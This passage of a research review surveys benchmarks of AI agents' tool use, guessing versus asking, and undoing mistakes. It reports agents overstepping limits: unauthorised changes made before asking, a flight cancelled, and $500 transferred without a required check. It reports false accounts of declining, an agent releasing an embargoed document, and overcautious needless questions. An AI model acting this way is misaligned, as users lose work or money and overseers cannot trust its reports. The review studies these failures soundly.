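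MEMTRACK's figure of a fifth and CARE-PO's of two thirds differ largely because they define unnecessary actions differently. A search that finds nothing looks removable afterwards, but the agent could not have known in advance that it would find nothing. Ye and colleagues also applied a mechanical rule that counted a call as a near-copy only if it used the same tool as another call, with nearly the same arguments and result. The rule flagged 1,307 of 7,964 calls (16%) by trained and untrained versions of the smaller model, which is much closer to MEMTRACK's figure.

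Qian, Su and colleagues (2025), in *CostBench*, measured waste by price. They gave each basic travel-planning tool a cost between 15 and 25, and calculated how much more an agent spent than the cheapest possible plan. They then repeated the calculation without the tasks that contained repeated or extra calls:

| Model | Average overspend, all tasks | Without tasks containing such calls |
|---|---|---|
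| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.221 | 0.200 |
| GPT-4o | 1.179 | 0.228 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.312 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| GPT-5 | 0.060 | 0.002 |

At those prices, DeepSeek's difference equals roughly one needless call in every ten tasks, and GPT-5's equals about one in all 381 tasks. GPT-5 did worse on longer tasks, where its average overspend was 0.311, or 0.029 without the affected tasks. CostBench distinguishes repeated calls from extra ones, but these averages combine them.

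None of these four studies counts no-ops, which MIST tests with its redundant requests.

### A constant push towards calling

A model might call a tool needlessly because it misreads the request, or because it has a built-in preference for calling tools regardless of the request. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, looked for this preference in six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The models called a tool in 92% to 99% of the cases that required one. When a request lacked necessary information, such as the name of the song to play, they correctly made no call in only 2% to 42% of cases.

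The researchers recorded each model's activations just before it began its reply. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes activations as a combination of a few "features" chosen from thousands. Some features were most active before the model called a tool, and others before it asked for information. Five or fewer features usually predicted the decision about as well as the full activations did.

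They then calculated a margin $m$, the average activity of the "call" features minus that of the "ask" features, and fitted the formula

$$\Pr(\text{call}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta m + \beta_0)}}$$

If the decision depended only on the balance between the two groups, $\beta_0$ would be zero, and a model with equal activity in both would call half the time. For Qwen3.5-4B, $\beta$ was 4.006 and $\beta_0$ about 2.135. At $m = 0$ this gives

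$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2.135}} \approx 0.894$$

The model called a tool 89% of the time when the two groups of features were equally active. It called a tool half the time only at $m = -0.533$, where the "ask" features were clearly stronger. All six models had a positive constant in the main analysis.

Equal activity in two chosen groups of features is not necessarily equal evidence, so the position of zero depends partly on how the researchers built the margin. They retrained the autoencoders with different settings and found the same push in 34 of 36 cases. Steering provides a more direct test. Shi and colleagues calculated the shift that would cancel the constant, $-\beta_0/\beta$, and added a matching vector to the activations while the model wrote its reply. They compared this with a prompt telling the model to ask when details were missing. For Qwen3.5-9B the results were:

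| Version | Correct when a call is needed | Correct when information is missing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 96.5% | 37.6% | 69.9% |
| Prompt | 67.7% | 79.4% | 73.0% |
| Steering | 91.7% | 54.6% | 75.0% |

Steering improved overall accuracy in four of the six models, made almost no difference to Gemma-3-4B and made Gemma-3-1B worse. The steered Qwen model still mishandled nearly half of the incomplete requests, so the constant explains only part of the problem.

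Reasoning before the reply also raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on incomplete requests, from 36% to 59%. The model apparently became better at recognising missing information, but its constant bias towards calling a tool remained.

Each of these decisions was a response to a single request, and the right alternative to calling a tool was to ask a question. Shi and colleagues did not test whether the same push toward calling one makes a model switch on a light that is already on.

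### What training rewards

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, can increase tool use. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to solve maths problems with a Python tool and rewarded only correct answers. During training, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem.

The researchers explain this with a condition for when a call pays off. Let $\Delta P$ be the increase in the chance of a correct answer, $\Delta C$ the added cost of the call, $R$ the reward for a correct answer, and $\lambda$ the weight that training gives to cost. A call is worthwhile if

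$$\Delta P > \frac{\lambda}{R}\,\Delta C$$

When training ignores cost, $\lambda$ is zero, and even a tiny gain justifies another call.

The trained model was also far more accurate than the original, so its extra calls were not necessarily wasted. Training with a second reward, which deducted 0.05 per call from the score for correct answers, gave better evidence that most calls contributed very little. Across three maths tests, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 5.1 to 1.7 rounds of calls per problem, while its average accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The 32-billion-parameter model went from 2.8 to 1.1 rounds, and its accuracy rose by 0.9 points.

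Shi and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B was already biased towards calling before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training lowered its overall call rate from 65.9% to 59.2%. This is consistent with the maths result, because later training can strengthen or weaken a model's initial bias towards calling, depending on what the training rewards.

The results of the maths experiments apply only partly to a home. A model can often do a sum without Python, but it needs at least one reading to determine whether a lamp is on, unless the prompt gives the lamp's state.

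### Prompts and penalties suppress needed calls too

Telling a model to use fewer tools takes little effort, but it is hard to limit the effect to needless calls. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) told models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly. The tasks ranged from easy ones to ones the models could almost never solve without tools. For each call avoided per task, Qwen3-4B lost 17.3 points of accuracy on easy tasks and 42.4 on hard ones. Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, gained slightly on easy and medium tasks and lost almost nothing on hard ones.

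The prompt in Shi and colleagues' experiment had a similar drawback. It more than doubled Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on incomplete requests, but the model then missed nearly a third of the calls it should have made. In OverAct, asking models to justify each planned call raised the ratio from 2.28 to 2.42. A step that removed unjustified calls lowered it to 1.74.

Sun and colleagues found that the models' activations before the reply contained the information needed to decide whether a task required a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that did not, a simple probe of these activations ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then used the probe to choose the reply's opening sentence, either "I can solve this directly without using a tool" or one announcing a tool call. This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%.

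Penalties in training can go wrong more dramatically. Ye and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with OTC-PO, an existing method that compares each attempt with the shortest successful one. After 300 training steps, the model had almost stopped using tools, averaging 0.01 calls per attempt. Their own method instead sets a fixed budget $B$ for each task before training and calculates the cost of an attempt as

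$$u = \frac{\text{calls} + \text{repeated calls}}{B} + (1 - \text{share of required evidence found})$$

A repeated call thus counts twice, and an agent gains nothing by skipping the search for evidence. At its low-effort setting, the 9-billion-parameter model cut its calls per GAIA question from 8.26 to 3.42, while its success rate fell from 40.2% to 39.8%. Of the calls removed, 58% were repeats, but the judge considered 21% necessary. The same model lost accuracy on all four sets of simpler questions, where there were fewer unnecessary calls to remove.

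### Whether to refuse a no-op

If the record shows the kitchen light as on and the user asks the assistant to turn it on, MIST's rules require the assistant to say that the light is already on and send no command. The rule depends on the record being correct, as it always is in a simulated home.

Sending the command anyway can make sense because real records can be wrong, for example when a bulb has missed an earlier command. If the light is off, sending "on" fixes the problem, and if it is already on, nothing changes. This works only if the command is idempotent and can still reach the device. If the bulb is dead, the command won't help, and confirming that the light is on would mislead the user.

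Zhang and colleagues did not apply OverAct's threshold to no-ops, but it shows how reliable the record must be before an assistant should skip a command. If leaving someone in the dark is 50 times as bad as sending a pointless command, the assistant should send the command when the chance that the record is wrong exceeds $1/(50+1)$, or about 2%.

The request itself is also evidence. People seldom ask for a light that they can see is on. If they are 20 times as likely to ask when it is off, and the record is wrong 1% of the time, the odds that it is wrong after the request are

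$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 20 \approx 0.20$$

which is a probability of about 17%, well above the threshold. With a record that is wrong only once in 10,000 cases, the probability is about 0.2%, and refusing makes sense. These numbers are only illustrative, and none of the benchmarks measures how often a household's records are wrong. A user in another room cannot see the light, so their request is weaker evidence.

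A fresh reading confirms the device's state only if it comes from the device itself, because a query that returns the stored record repeats any error in it. If the command is idempotent, the assistant can send it and tell the user what the record showed: "The kitchen light was listed as on, but I've sent the command again." If the command is unsafe to repeat, such as "dispense" to a pet feeder, the assistant should report what the record shows and ask before sending anything.

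## Tests of guessing and asking

An assistant that asks before giving a pet a second meal takes a few seconds of the user's time to avoid a mistake it can't undo. For most requests, it's less obvious whether asking is worth the interruption, and a question helps only if the user has the missing information.

### Ask the user or check the home

In the earlier example of the two bedroom lamps, the assistant needs to ask which one the user means only if the lamps' state doesn't make that clear.

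Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, describe an airline customer who wants a later flight. One agent asks what the customer prefers, but also asks for a ticket number it could have looked up. Another looks up the reservation and the available flights, but never asks what "later" means and books the wrong flight. A good agent asks about the preference and looks up everything else.

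An agent can look up most of the information it is missing. Li and colleagues classified 19,022 events from τ-bench, a test with shop and airline customers. In 89.1% of them the agent lacked a fact about the records, rules or tools, and in 10.9% it lacked something only the customer knew. An airline has far more records and rules than a home, so the share an agent can look up may be smaller in a home.

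To tell the two apart, their method samples $K = 5$ readings of the user's goal and predicts the agent's next action under each. Let $p_k$ be the predicted probabilities under reading $k$, and $\bar{p}$ their average. Entropy $H$ measures how spread out the probabilities are, and is zero when one action is certain. The total uncertainty splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\Big[H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k)\Big]}_{\text{for the user to settle}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k)}_{\text{for the agent to check}}$$

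When both bedroom lamps are off, reading the request as "front" makes one action certain and reading it as "back" makes another certain, so every $H(p_k)$ is zero. If the two readings are equally common, averaging them gives each action a probability of 50%, with an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. All of this uncertainty is about what the user meant, so the agent should ask. "Turn off the lamp I left on" has only one reading, but an agent that hasn't looked at the lamps gives each a 50% chance of being the one left on. The entropy is again 0.69, but the agent can resolve this uncertainty by checking the lamps.

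If the user's part exceeds a threshold, the agent asks the user. If it doesn't, but the other part exceeds a second threshold, the agent checks. If neither part exceeds its threshold, the agent acts. The agent asks first because what is worth checking can depend on what the user wants.

With the small model Qwen3-8B as the agent, average success on the shop and airline tasks was 17.4% without the method, 25.2% when the agent could only ask, 22.9% when it could only check, and 28.2% when it could do both. A second small model, trained for the purpose, wrote the questions. Checking alone raised success on airline tasks from 18% to 30% but lowered it on shop tasks from 16.8% to 15.7%.

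### When a question is worth asking

Let $p$ be the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong, $L$ the cost of a wrong guess, and $q$ the cost of asking. If the user's answer settles the matter, asking costs $q$ and guessing costs $pL$ on average. The assistant should therefore ask when

$$pL > q, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{q}{L}$$

Only the ratio of the two penalties matters, so we can set the penalty for asking a question to 1. Suppose the penalty for turning on the wrong lamp is 4, because the user has to notice, repeat the request and wait. The penalty for unlocking the wrong door is much higher, 1,000 in the table, because the door may stay unlocked all night without anyone noticing.

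| Request | Chance of a wrong guess | Average cost of guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Turn on the bedroom lamp", no clue which | 50% | 2 | Ask |
| The same, from a user who nearly always means the front one | 10% | 0.4 | Act |
| "Unlock the door", from a user who nearly always means the front one | 10% | 100 | Ask |
| The same, with stronger evidence | 1% | 10 | Ask |

The assistant should ask about the lamp only if the chance of a mistake is above 25%, and about the lock only if it is above 0.1%. These thresholds come from made-up numbers, but any plausible numbers would also put them far apart. MIST's rule that the assistant must ask whenever a command fits several devices in effect assumes that questions never inconvenience the user.

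The same reasoning applies to checking before asking. Suppose a check has penalty $v$ and settles the matter with probability $s$, and asking has penalty $q$. Checking first then has an average penalty of $v + (1-s)q$, which is less than $q$ whenever $v < sq$. Reading the state of two lamps has almost no penalty, so it is worth doing even if it seldom helps.

### SABench: every change against a list of permissions

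Measuring guesses requires a record of what the user actually permitted. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with an explicit set of authorised changes, $A_{\text{explicit}}$. A program collects the set $W$ of changes that the agent successfully made, and computes

$$\text{unauthorised changes} = W \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}})$$

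$A_{\text{implicit}}$ allows one bookkeeping change, marking a message as read while handling it. The program also replays the changes on the starting state to check whether the agent met the goal, and no part of the scoring uses a language model as a judge. For an ambiguous request the authorised set is empty, so any change the agent makes before asking a question counts as a violation.

The tasks contain four kinds of trap:

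| Trap | Example | Runs with an unauthorised change |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Forward Alice's Q3 Plan email", when one thread has two such emails | 38.8% |
| Extra action | Replying to a customer about an outage, and also commenting on the internal ticket | 11.0% |
| Wrong target | Replying to an older or look-alike email instead of the latest request | 7.8% |
| Knock-on effect | Moving a meeting, and also sending new invitations to outside partners | 6.5% |

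Eleven models attempted every task once, making 2,211 runs. Each model received the complete starting state and a system prompt telling it to ask a concise question instead of guessing when a request was ambiguous. In 192 of the 495 runs with an ambiguous request (38.8%), the model changed something before asking. In 281 it asked a question that distinguished at least two candidates, and in the other 22 it did neither.

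The agents met the goal in 89.2% of all runs, and 12.8% of those successful runs (252) also contained an unauthorised change. However, 192 of the 252 were on ambiguous tasks, which have no goal condition, so the program counts the goal as met whatever the agent does. On the 156 tasks with a clear request, 60 of 1,477 successful runs (4.1%) contained an unauthorised change. This is the better estimate of how often an agent does what the user asked but also makes an unauthorised change.

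Models that completed similar shares of the tasks differed widely in how often they overstepped:

| Model | Goal met | Any unauthorised change | Acted before asking, ambiguous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 12.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% | 62.2% |
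| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% | 60.0% |

### Linked records

Agents guessed far more often when the possible targets were connected to other records:

| Target of the request | Any unauthorised change, all tasks | Acted before asking, ambiguous tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Stands alone | 9.4% | 10.6% |
| Can reach people outside the organisation | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| Has related records in another tool | 21.0% | 62.2% |
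| Belongs to a thread, series or group of tickets | 22.1% | 76.1% |

The models nearly always held back from choosing when the candidates were separate items, but usually picked one when they were two emails in one thread, or an email and a ticket about the same problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* describes this as an association, not a proven effect. The 76.1% figure comes from only eight tasks built from very few templates, so some other feature of those templates could be responsible.

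Home devices have linked records too. "Cancel my 7:00 alarm" may mean tomorrow's alarm or the whole weekly series, and turning off one light may affect a group it belongs to. Nobody has run SABench's comparison on devices.

People don't always agree with how SABench classifies requests as ambiguous or clear. Three volunteers judged whether the assistant needed to ask a question, and reached a clear majority on 61 tasks. They wanted a question in 10 of the 13 tasks classified as ambiguous and in 8 of the 48 classified as clear. Some of the recorded guesses are therefore defensible, as are some of the questions counted as needless.

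### Needless questions and the price of caution

An agent could avoid every violation on ambiguous tasks by asking about everything. To detect this, the researchers counted runs on clear tasks in which the agent changed nothing, failed the goal and ended with a question. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which guessed least, had the highest rate of such runs, at 17.3%. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest, at 2.6%, but guessed on 40% of ambiguous tasks. Part of Gemini 3.1 Pro's good record on ambiguous tasks therefore seems to come from a general readiness to ask rather than a better sense of when a question is needed.

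The researchers also tried two stronger prompts on all 45 ambiguous tasks and 70 clear tasks with linked records. The first required the agent to stop and ask before contacting anyone outside the organisation or changing anything the user hadn't named. The second required it to list its intended changes before making them.

| Model | Prompt | Any unauthorised change | Goal met |
|---|---|---|---|
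| GPT-5.4 | Original | 18.3% | 95.7% |
| | Ask first | 5.2% | 79.1% |
| | List changes | 13.0% | 91.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Original | 25.2% | 93.9% |
| | Ask first | 12.2% | 80.0% |
| | List changes | 20.0% | 87.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | Original | 24.3% | 97.4% |
| | Ask first | 7.0% | 84.3% |
| | List changes | 13.0% | 95.7% |

Asking first removed between half and nearly three quarters of the unauthorised changes. The overall completion rates understate the loss in completed tasks, because they count the 45 ambiguous tasks as met in every row. Among the 70 clear tasks, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from about 93% to 66%. However, SABench ends the run when the agent asks a question. A real user would say "yes, go ahead", and the agent would often finish the task one turn later. The figures therefore measure how often the prompt caused an interruption rather than how much work it would leave undone.

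### AgentAbstain: pairs that reward neither habit

SABench's main score penalises only acting, so needless questions have to be counted separately. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines both errors in a single score by testing agents on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair differ in exactly one respect, which may be a phrase in the request, a value in the environment or a tool. The agent should go ahead with one task and decline or ask a question in the other. It gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly.

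An agent that always acts passes every task of the first kind and none of the second, so it passes no pairs. An agent that always refuses also passes none. Suppose an agent ignores the content and acts with probability $a$. Even if it performs every action perfectly, its chance of passing a pair is

$$a(1-a) \le \frac{1}{4}$$

and it can't average more than 25%.

About half of the tasks ask for a change and half for a report. If the task asks for a change, a program checks the call trace to see whether the agent made it, and GPT-5.4 judges whether the agent declined or asked a question in its reply. The agent must get both the action and the reply right. Reports involve no change to check, so the grade depends entirely on GPT-5.4, which is also one of the 17 models tested.

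Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%, and GPT-4o scored lowest at 33.0%. Across all models, agents passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back. Gemini passed more of the tasks that called for action than Opus did, 90.5% to 76.5%, but fewer of those that called for holding back, 65.4% to 79.0%. A developer choosing between the two for a home with electric locks would want those separate figures.

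Results varied more by the reason for holding back than by model. The averages below come from the published scores of the 17 models.

| Reason to hold back | Average pairs passed | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks a tool it needs | 67% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 96.7% |
| A tool fails during the task | 56% | GPT-5.5, 76.1% |
| A risk comes to light during the task | 55% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 74.2% |
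| The request lacks a value | 51% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 69.4% |
| The request has several readings | 39% | GLM-5, 53.3% |
| The action has high stakes | 36% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 53.3% |
| The request contradicts itself | 33% | Claude Opus 4.7, 68.6% |
| Two sources of evidence disagree | 28% | Claude Opus 4.7, 40.0% |

Each reason has only 30 to 39 pairs, so one pair changes a model's score by about three points, but the overall pattern is clear. Agents did best when something was visibly missing or broken, and much worse when every tool worked and the problem lay in the meaning of the request or the evidence. A home assistant choosing between two plausible lamps faces the second kind of problem, because a call to either lamp would succeed.

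Liu and colleagues found almost no connection between a model's ability to do a task and its ability to recognize when not to do it. A model that passed the first test in a pair, which required doing the task, was if anything slightly less likely to pass the second, which required holding back.

Agents were also no more careful when a mistake would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that asked for a change and 61.8% of those that asked only for a report. Under the rule derived above, an agent should be more willing to hold back when an error would do more harm. A wrong report can also do harm, so this comparison is only a rough test, but the low score on high-stakes actions suggests the same weakness.

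### Acting first and declining afterwards

When the agent should have held back, it did so and told the user in 59.9% of runs. In another 17.8% it held back without telling the user, who might assume the job was done. In 19.7% it went ahead. In the remaining 2.6%, or 115 runs, it acted but claimed to have declined.

In one task, a user asked an agent to cancel a flight and rebook, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before they raised the contradiction, which left the user without a seat. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that a required check was unavailable. In about one in ten of the tasks where they should not have made a change, these two models made one and then claimed to have declined.

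A judge that reads only the reply would count such a run as a success, because the agent claims there that it declined. Checking only the call trace would reveal the cancellation but miss the false assurance. A comparable failure in a home would be an assistant unlocking the back door and then asking which door the user meant.

### Correct by a lucky guess

Checking only the final state can hide guessing. *EGOUSEBENCH* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that see through a camera worn by a person and carry out that person's requests on simulated websites. In 28 of the tasks, the request could refer to several objects in view. The agent could ask for clarification, and its first question always received an answer that resolved the ambiguity. The score depended only on the final state of the website.

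The researchers read all 78 successful runs by four models on these tasks. In 69 of them, the agent made its selection while at least two plausible objects remained, each requiring a different choice. In three it had asked and received an answer, in three it had enough evidence without asking, and the last three were unclear. Across successful and failed runs, six models asked a question in 3 of 168. GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October 2026 and far newer than the models in SABench, asked once in 28 tasks.

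Terra still chose correctly in 23 of the 28 tasks (82%). A random choice between two equally likely objects would be right about half the time, so in many of these tasks one object was probably the likelier choice. Guessing may even have been the better policy under the rule for asking, since the chance of error was 18% and the user can edit the shopping basket. EgoUseBench's prompt listed asking as an available action but, unlike SABench's, had no instruction to ask when in doubt. The results are therefore stronger evidence that final-state checks can't detect guessing than that the guesses were unreasonable.

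### The model and the software around it

How often an assistant asks also depends on its harness, the software that assembles the prompt, passes on tool calls and decides when a run ends. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested each of five models with four harnesses on 48 computing and office tasks. Each task had one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the restrictions were either vague or missing. Running every combination three times gave 20,160 runs.

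On average across the incomplete versions, agents asked a question in 26.6% of runs with the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. The rates varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models, although NullClaw accounts for most of that difference. A test of a bare model may therefore be a poor predictor of how often a finished product will ask. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw also raised the success of one DeepSeek model by 8.6 points and lowered that of GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.1.

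No user answered the questions in these runs. To estimate how the runs would have gone with answers, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version. This assumes the user supplies everything that was missing, so the estimate is optimistic.

| What the request left out | Task completed | Completed within all restrictions | Estimate with questions answered |
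|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| The context, such as which file to use | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The restrictions | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Answers would have let agents complete many tasks with a missing goal but almost none with missing restrictions. An agent without a goal gets stuck and has a reason to ask, but an agent without the restrictions can finish the job and never find out that it broke one. The zero is partly due to the test's design, since agents could hardly obey rules they hadn't been told. Households have similar unstated rules, such as never running the vacuum while the baby sleeps, and an assistant is unlikely to ask about a rule it has no reason to suspect.

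### Why models guess

Experiments and run records give some answers, though none is a full explanation.

- **Missing instructions explain part of it.** Models guessed in 38.8% of SABench's ambiguous runs despite an instruction to ask. A stricter instruction cut unauthorised changes by more than half, so wording matters, but 5% to 12% of runs still contained one.
- **Agents often have the information they need.** In AgentAbstain's tasks where the reason to stop appears only during the work, 74% of failures came after the agent had received that reason in a tool's result. In one run GPT-5.4 read out a label saying that a document was confidential and under embargo, and then produced its contents.
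- **Some models have a constant push towards calling a tool.** The steering experiment by Shi and colleagues is the most direct causal evidence, but it covers only small models.
- **The arrangement around the model matters.** The same models asked at different rates in different harnesses, and most models in SMH-Bench handled ambiguous requests better when they could query the home.

Other explanations have not been tested in these studies. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, whose work Liu and colleagues summarise, argue that tests which reward only completed tasks teach agents to comply. This fits the results on EgoUseBench, where a lucky guess earns full marks. It also fits the uneven progress between model generations. Newer Claude and Gemini models are better at holding back than earlier ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models are better at acting but worse at holding back. But developers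 change many things between generations, so a proper test would train the same model with and without a reward for asking.

It is also unclear whether models miss an ambiguity or recognise it and ignore the instruction. Neither SABench nor MIST can distinguish between the two. The embargoed document shows that an agent can read out a warning and still go ahead, but one run can't show how common this is.

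### The case against frequent asking

Asking can lower an agent's overall performance, as Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, found by trying the alternatives from identical starting points. They stopped agents at 1,036 decision points in ToolSandbox, the simulated phone, and copied the state. In each copy they forced one type of action for a single turn, such as asking, searching or making an irreversible change, and then let the agent continue by itself. They scored each outcome as

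$$Q = \text{success} - \lambda \times \text{interaction cost} - \eta \times \text{irreversible error}$$

where an irreversible error is a permanent change made without the required permission. This is the rule for asking in a more general form, with the costs of questions and mistakes set by $\lambda$ and $\eta$.

The researchers compared 18 ways of choosing an action. Always making an irreversible change when possible came last, scoring 0.210 below the best fixed choice. Always asking came second to last, at 0.165 below the best fixed choice, and did worse than choosing at random, which was 0.063 below it. Always searching was only 0.007 below it, which agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that most missing information is available without asking the user.

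These rankings depend on the weights $\lambda$ and $\eta$, which were both 1. The penalty for an unauthorised permanent change was therefore no larger than for a failed task, and for a door lock it should be much larger. Asking a single question didn't make the rest of the run safe. Agents went on to make an irreversible error in 4.3% of the runs that began with a forced question, compared with 3.7% of those that began with a forced irreversible change. The two groups don't match exactly, because an irreversible change was possible at only about a fifth of the decision points. Liu, Jiao and colleagues also trained a controller to choose among the actions. It improved task scores but increased irreversible errors, and they don't claim that it improves safety.

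The tests also contain far more ambiguity than ordinary use probably does. In SABench 22% of the tasks are ambiguous, and in AgentAbstain the agent should hold back in half. Suppose instead that 5 in every 100 household requests are ambiguous, and that an assistant behaves as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in SABench. It would ask at most 4 useful questions per 100 requests, and about 16 needless ones:

$$95 \times 0.173 \approx 16.4$$

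About four in five of its questions would then be needless. An assistant with Gemini 3 Flash's rates would ask about 2.5 needless questions and at most 3 useful ones, but it would guess at 2 of the 5 ambiguous requests. Many users would prefer this second assistant for lamps, but the first is better for locks, ovens and payments, where a wrong guess does far more harm than a question. The same product can do both if its software requires confirmation for these and lets the assistant decide when to ask about everything else.

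## Tests of undoing mistakes and recovering from faults

An assistant that guesses which lamp to turn on will sometimes choose the wrong one and have to undo the mistake. To undo an action, it needs to know what the action changed and what the earlier value was, and to have a command that restores that value.

Some mistakes need less than this. In the earlier speaker example, setting the volume to 30 overwrites the mistaken 50. But if the assistant turned on the wrong bedroom lamp, it has to turn that lamp off as well as turn on the right one. If it sent a message to the wrong person and that person has read it, no command can reverse that, even if the assistant knows exactly what it did.

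### Which actions can be undone

Classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, has a definition of reversibility that Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, take as their starting point. An action $a$ is reversible in state $H$ if some sequence of further actions $b_1, \dots, b_n$ leads back to $H$:

$$T(\dots T(T(H, a), b_1) \dots, b_n) = H$$

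The sequence of commands that undoes an action can depend on the device's state. "Lower by 10" undoes "raise by 10" for a light at 40, but a light at 95 rises only to 100 and then drops to 90. The definition also requires only that such a sequence exists, so "set to 40" counts as reversible on any dimmable light, even if the assistant didn't note the earlier brightness and can't tell which command would restore it.

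An action is compensable if it can't be undone but a later action can produce an acceptable substitute with a known loss, as a refund does for a mistaken purchase. Database designers have used sagas for this since the 1980s. A saga pairs each step of a long transaction with a compensating action, and if a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order. An action is irreversible if it has neither an undo nor an acceptable substitute.

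In *Can You Undo It?* (November 2026), Waghmare and Sufi proposed a finer scale of five reversibility classes, each with a suggested rule for AI agents. The household examples below are illustrations.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Act | Read the thermostat |
| R1 | Restorable | Act, then notify | Edit a private routine after saving the old version |
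| R2 | Compensable | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | Order something refundable |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Ask every time | Change who can open the front door |
| R4 | Irreversible | Never act without authorisation | Send a message |

In this scheme, an agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if a full record of that state exists, the agent can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. The third requirement is why deleting a message doesn't undo sending it.

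The scheme suits files and databases better than homes. Its description of R3 includes changes to physical state, so an assistant that followed it literally would ask before switching on any lamp. A developer can lower a class by documenting the reason, unless the action discloses information. The labels are uncertain even for software. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools, but when Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were stricter.

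Their experiments also showed that undoing a mistake can erase someone else's work. In eight tests, an agent edited a file, another person edited it afterwards, and the test software then restored the saved copy. Each time, this removed both the agent's mistake and the other person's work. A method that merged the changes kept the later work when it was in a different paragraph, and left the file alone when both edits affected the same line.

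The same thing could happen in a home if the assistant applied a "movie" scene by mistake and the user then dimmed the hall light by hand. Restoring the whole earlier state would undo the user's change too. The assistant should restore only the devices it changed, and only if they still have the values it gave them.

### Blocking what cannot be undone

Kang and colleagues used reversibility to stop mistakes in advance. Before each call that changes something, their program looks in a handwritten list for commands that would undo it. Each undoing step $u$ gets a score $\phi(u)$ between 0 and 1, and the weakest step determines the score of the whole sequence $\pi$:

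$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

The program refuses the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. The researchers tested this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The average task score improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and service. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.351 to 0.462 on airline tasks, but the stronger Qwen3.5-27B's score fell from 0.383 to 0.173 on shop tasks.

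Refusals can prevent a weak model's mistakes, but they also block irreversible actions that the customer wants. Kang and colleagues point out that the task score doesn't directly measure prevented harm, so refusals could have some benefit that the lower scores don't reflect.

### When the user points out the mistake

Users can correct an assistant before or after it acts. Nearly all the separate evidence concerns corrections within a single spoken request, before the assistant should have acted.

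For *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded 12 people making 100 requests to simulated services such as flight search and banking. Some speakers changed a detail partway through, for example asking for a flight to one city and then naming another. To pass, a system had to make exactly the expected calls to the services, with every argument correct. Five of the six systems processed speech directly, while the sixth chained separate programs for recognising speech, choosing calls and speaking.

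| System | All requests passed | Requests with a self-correction passed | Calls made before the user finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60.0% | 58.8% | 10.8% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49.0% | 47.1% | 17.9% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 16.9% |
| Ultravox | 41.0% | 35.3% | 23.2% |
| Grok | 43.0% | 29.4% | 41.6% |
| Separate programs | 45.0% | 17.6% | – |

Lin and colleagues count self-corrections among the most consistent failures. The scores support this for Gemini Live 3.1, Grok and the chained system, but the two best systems did almost as well on corrected requests as on all requests. The sample is also so small that one recording seems to move a score by about six percentage points, because every published score is a multiple of 1/17, even though the paper describes 21 recordings with self-corrections.

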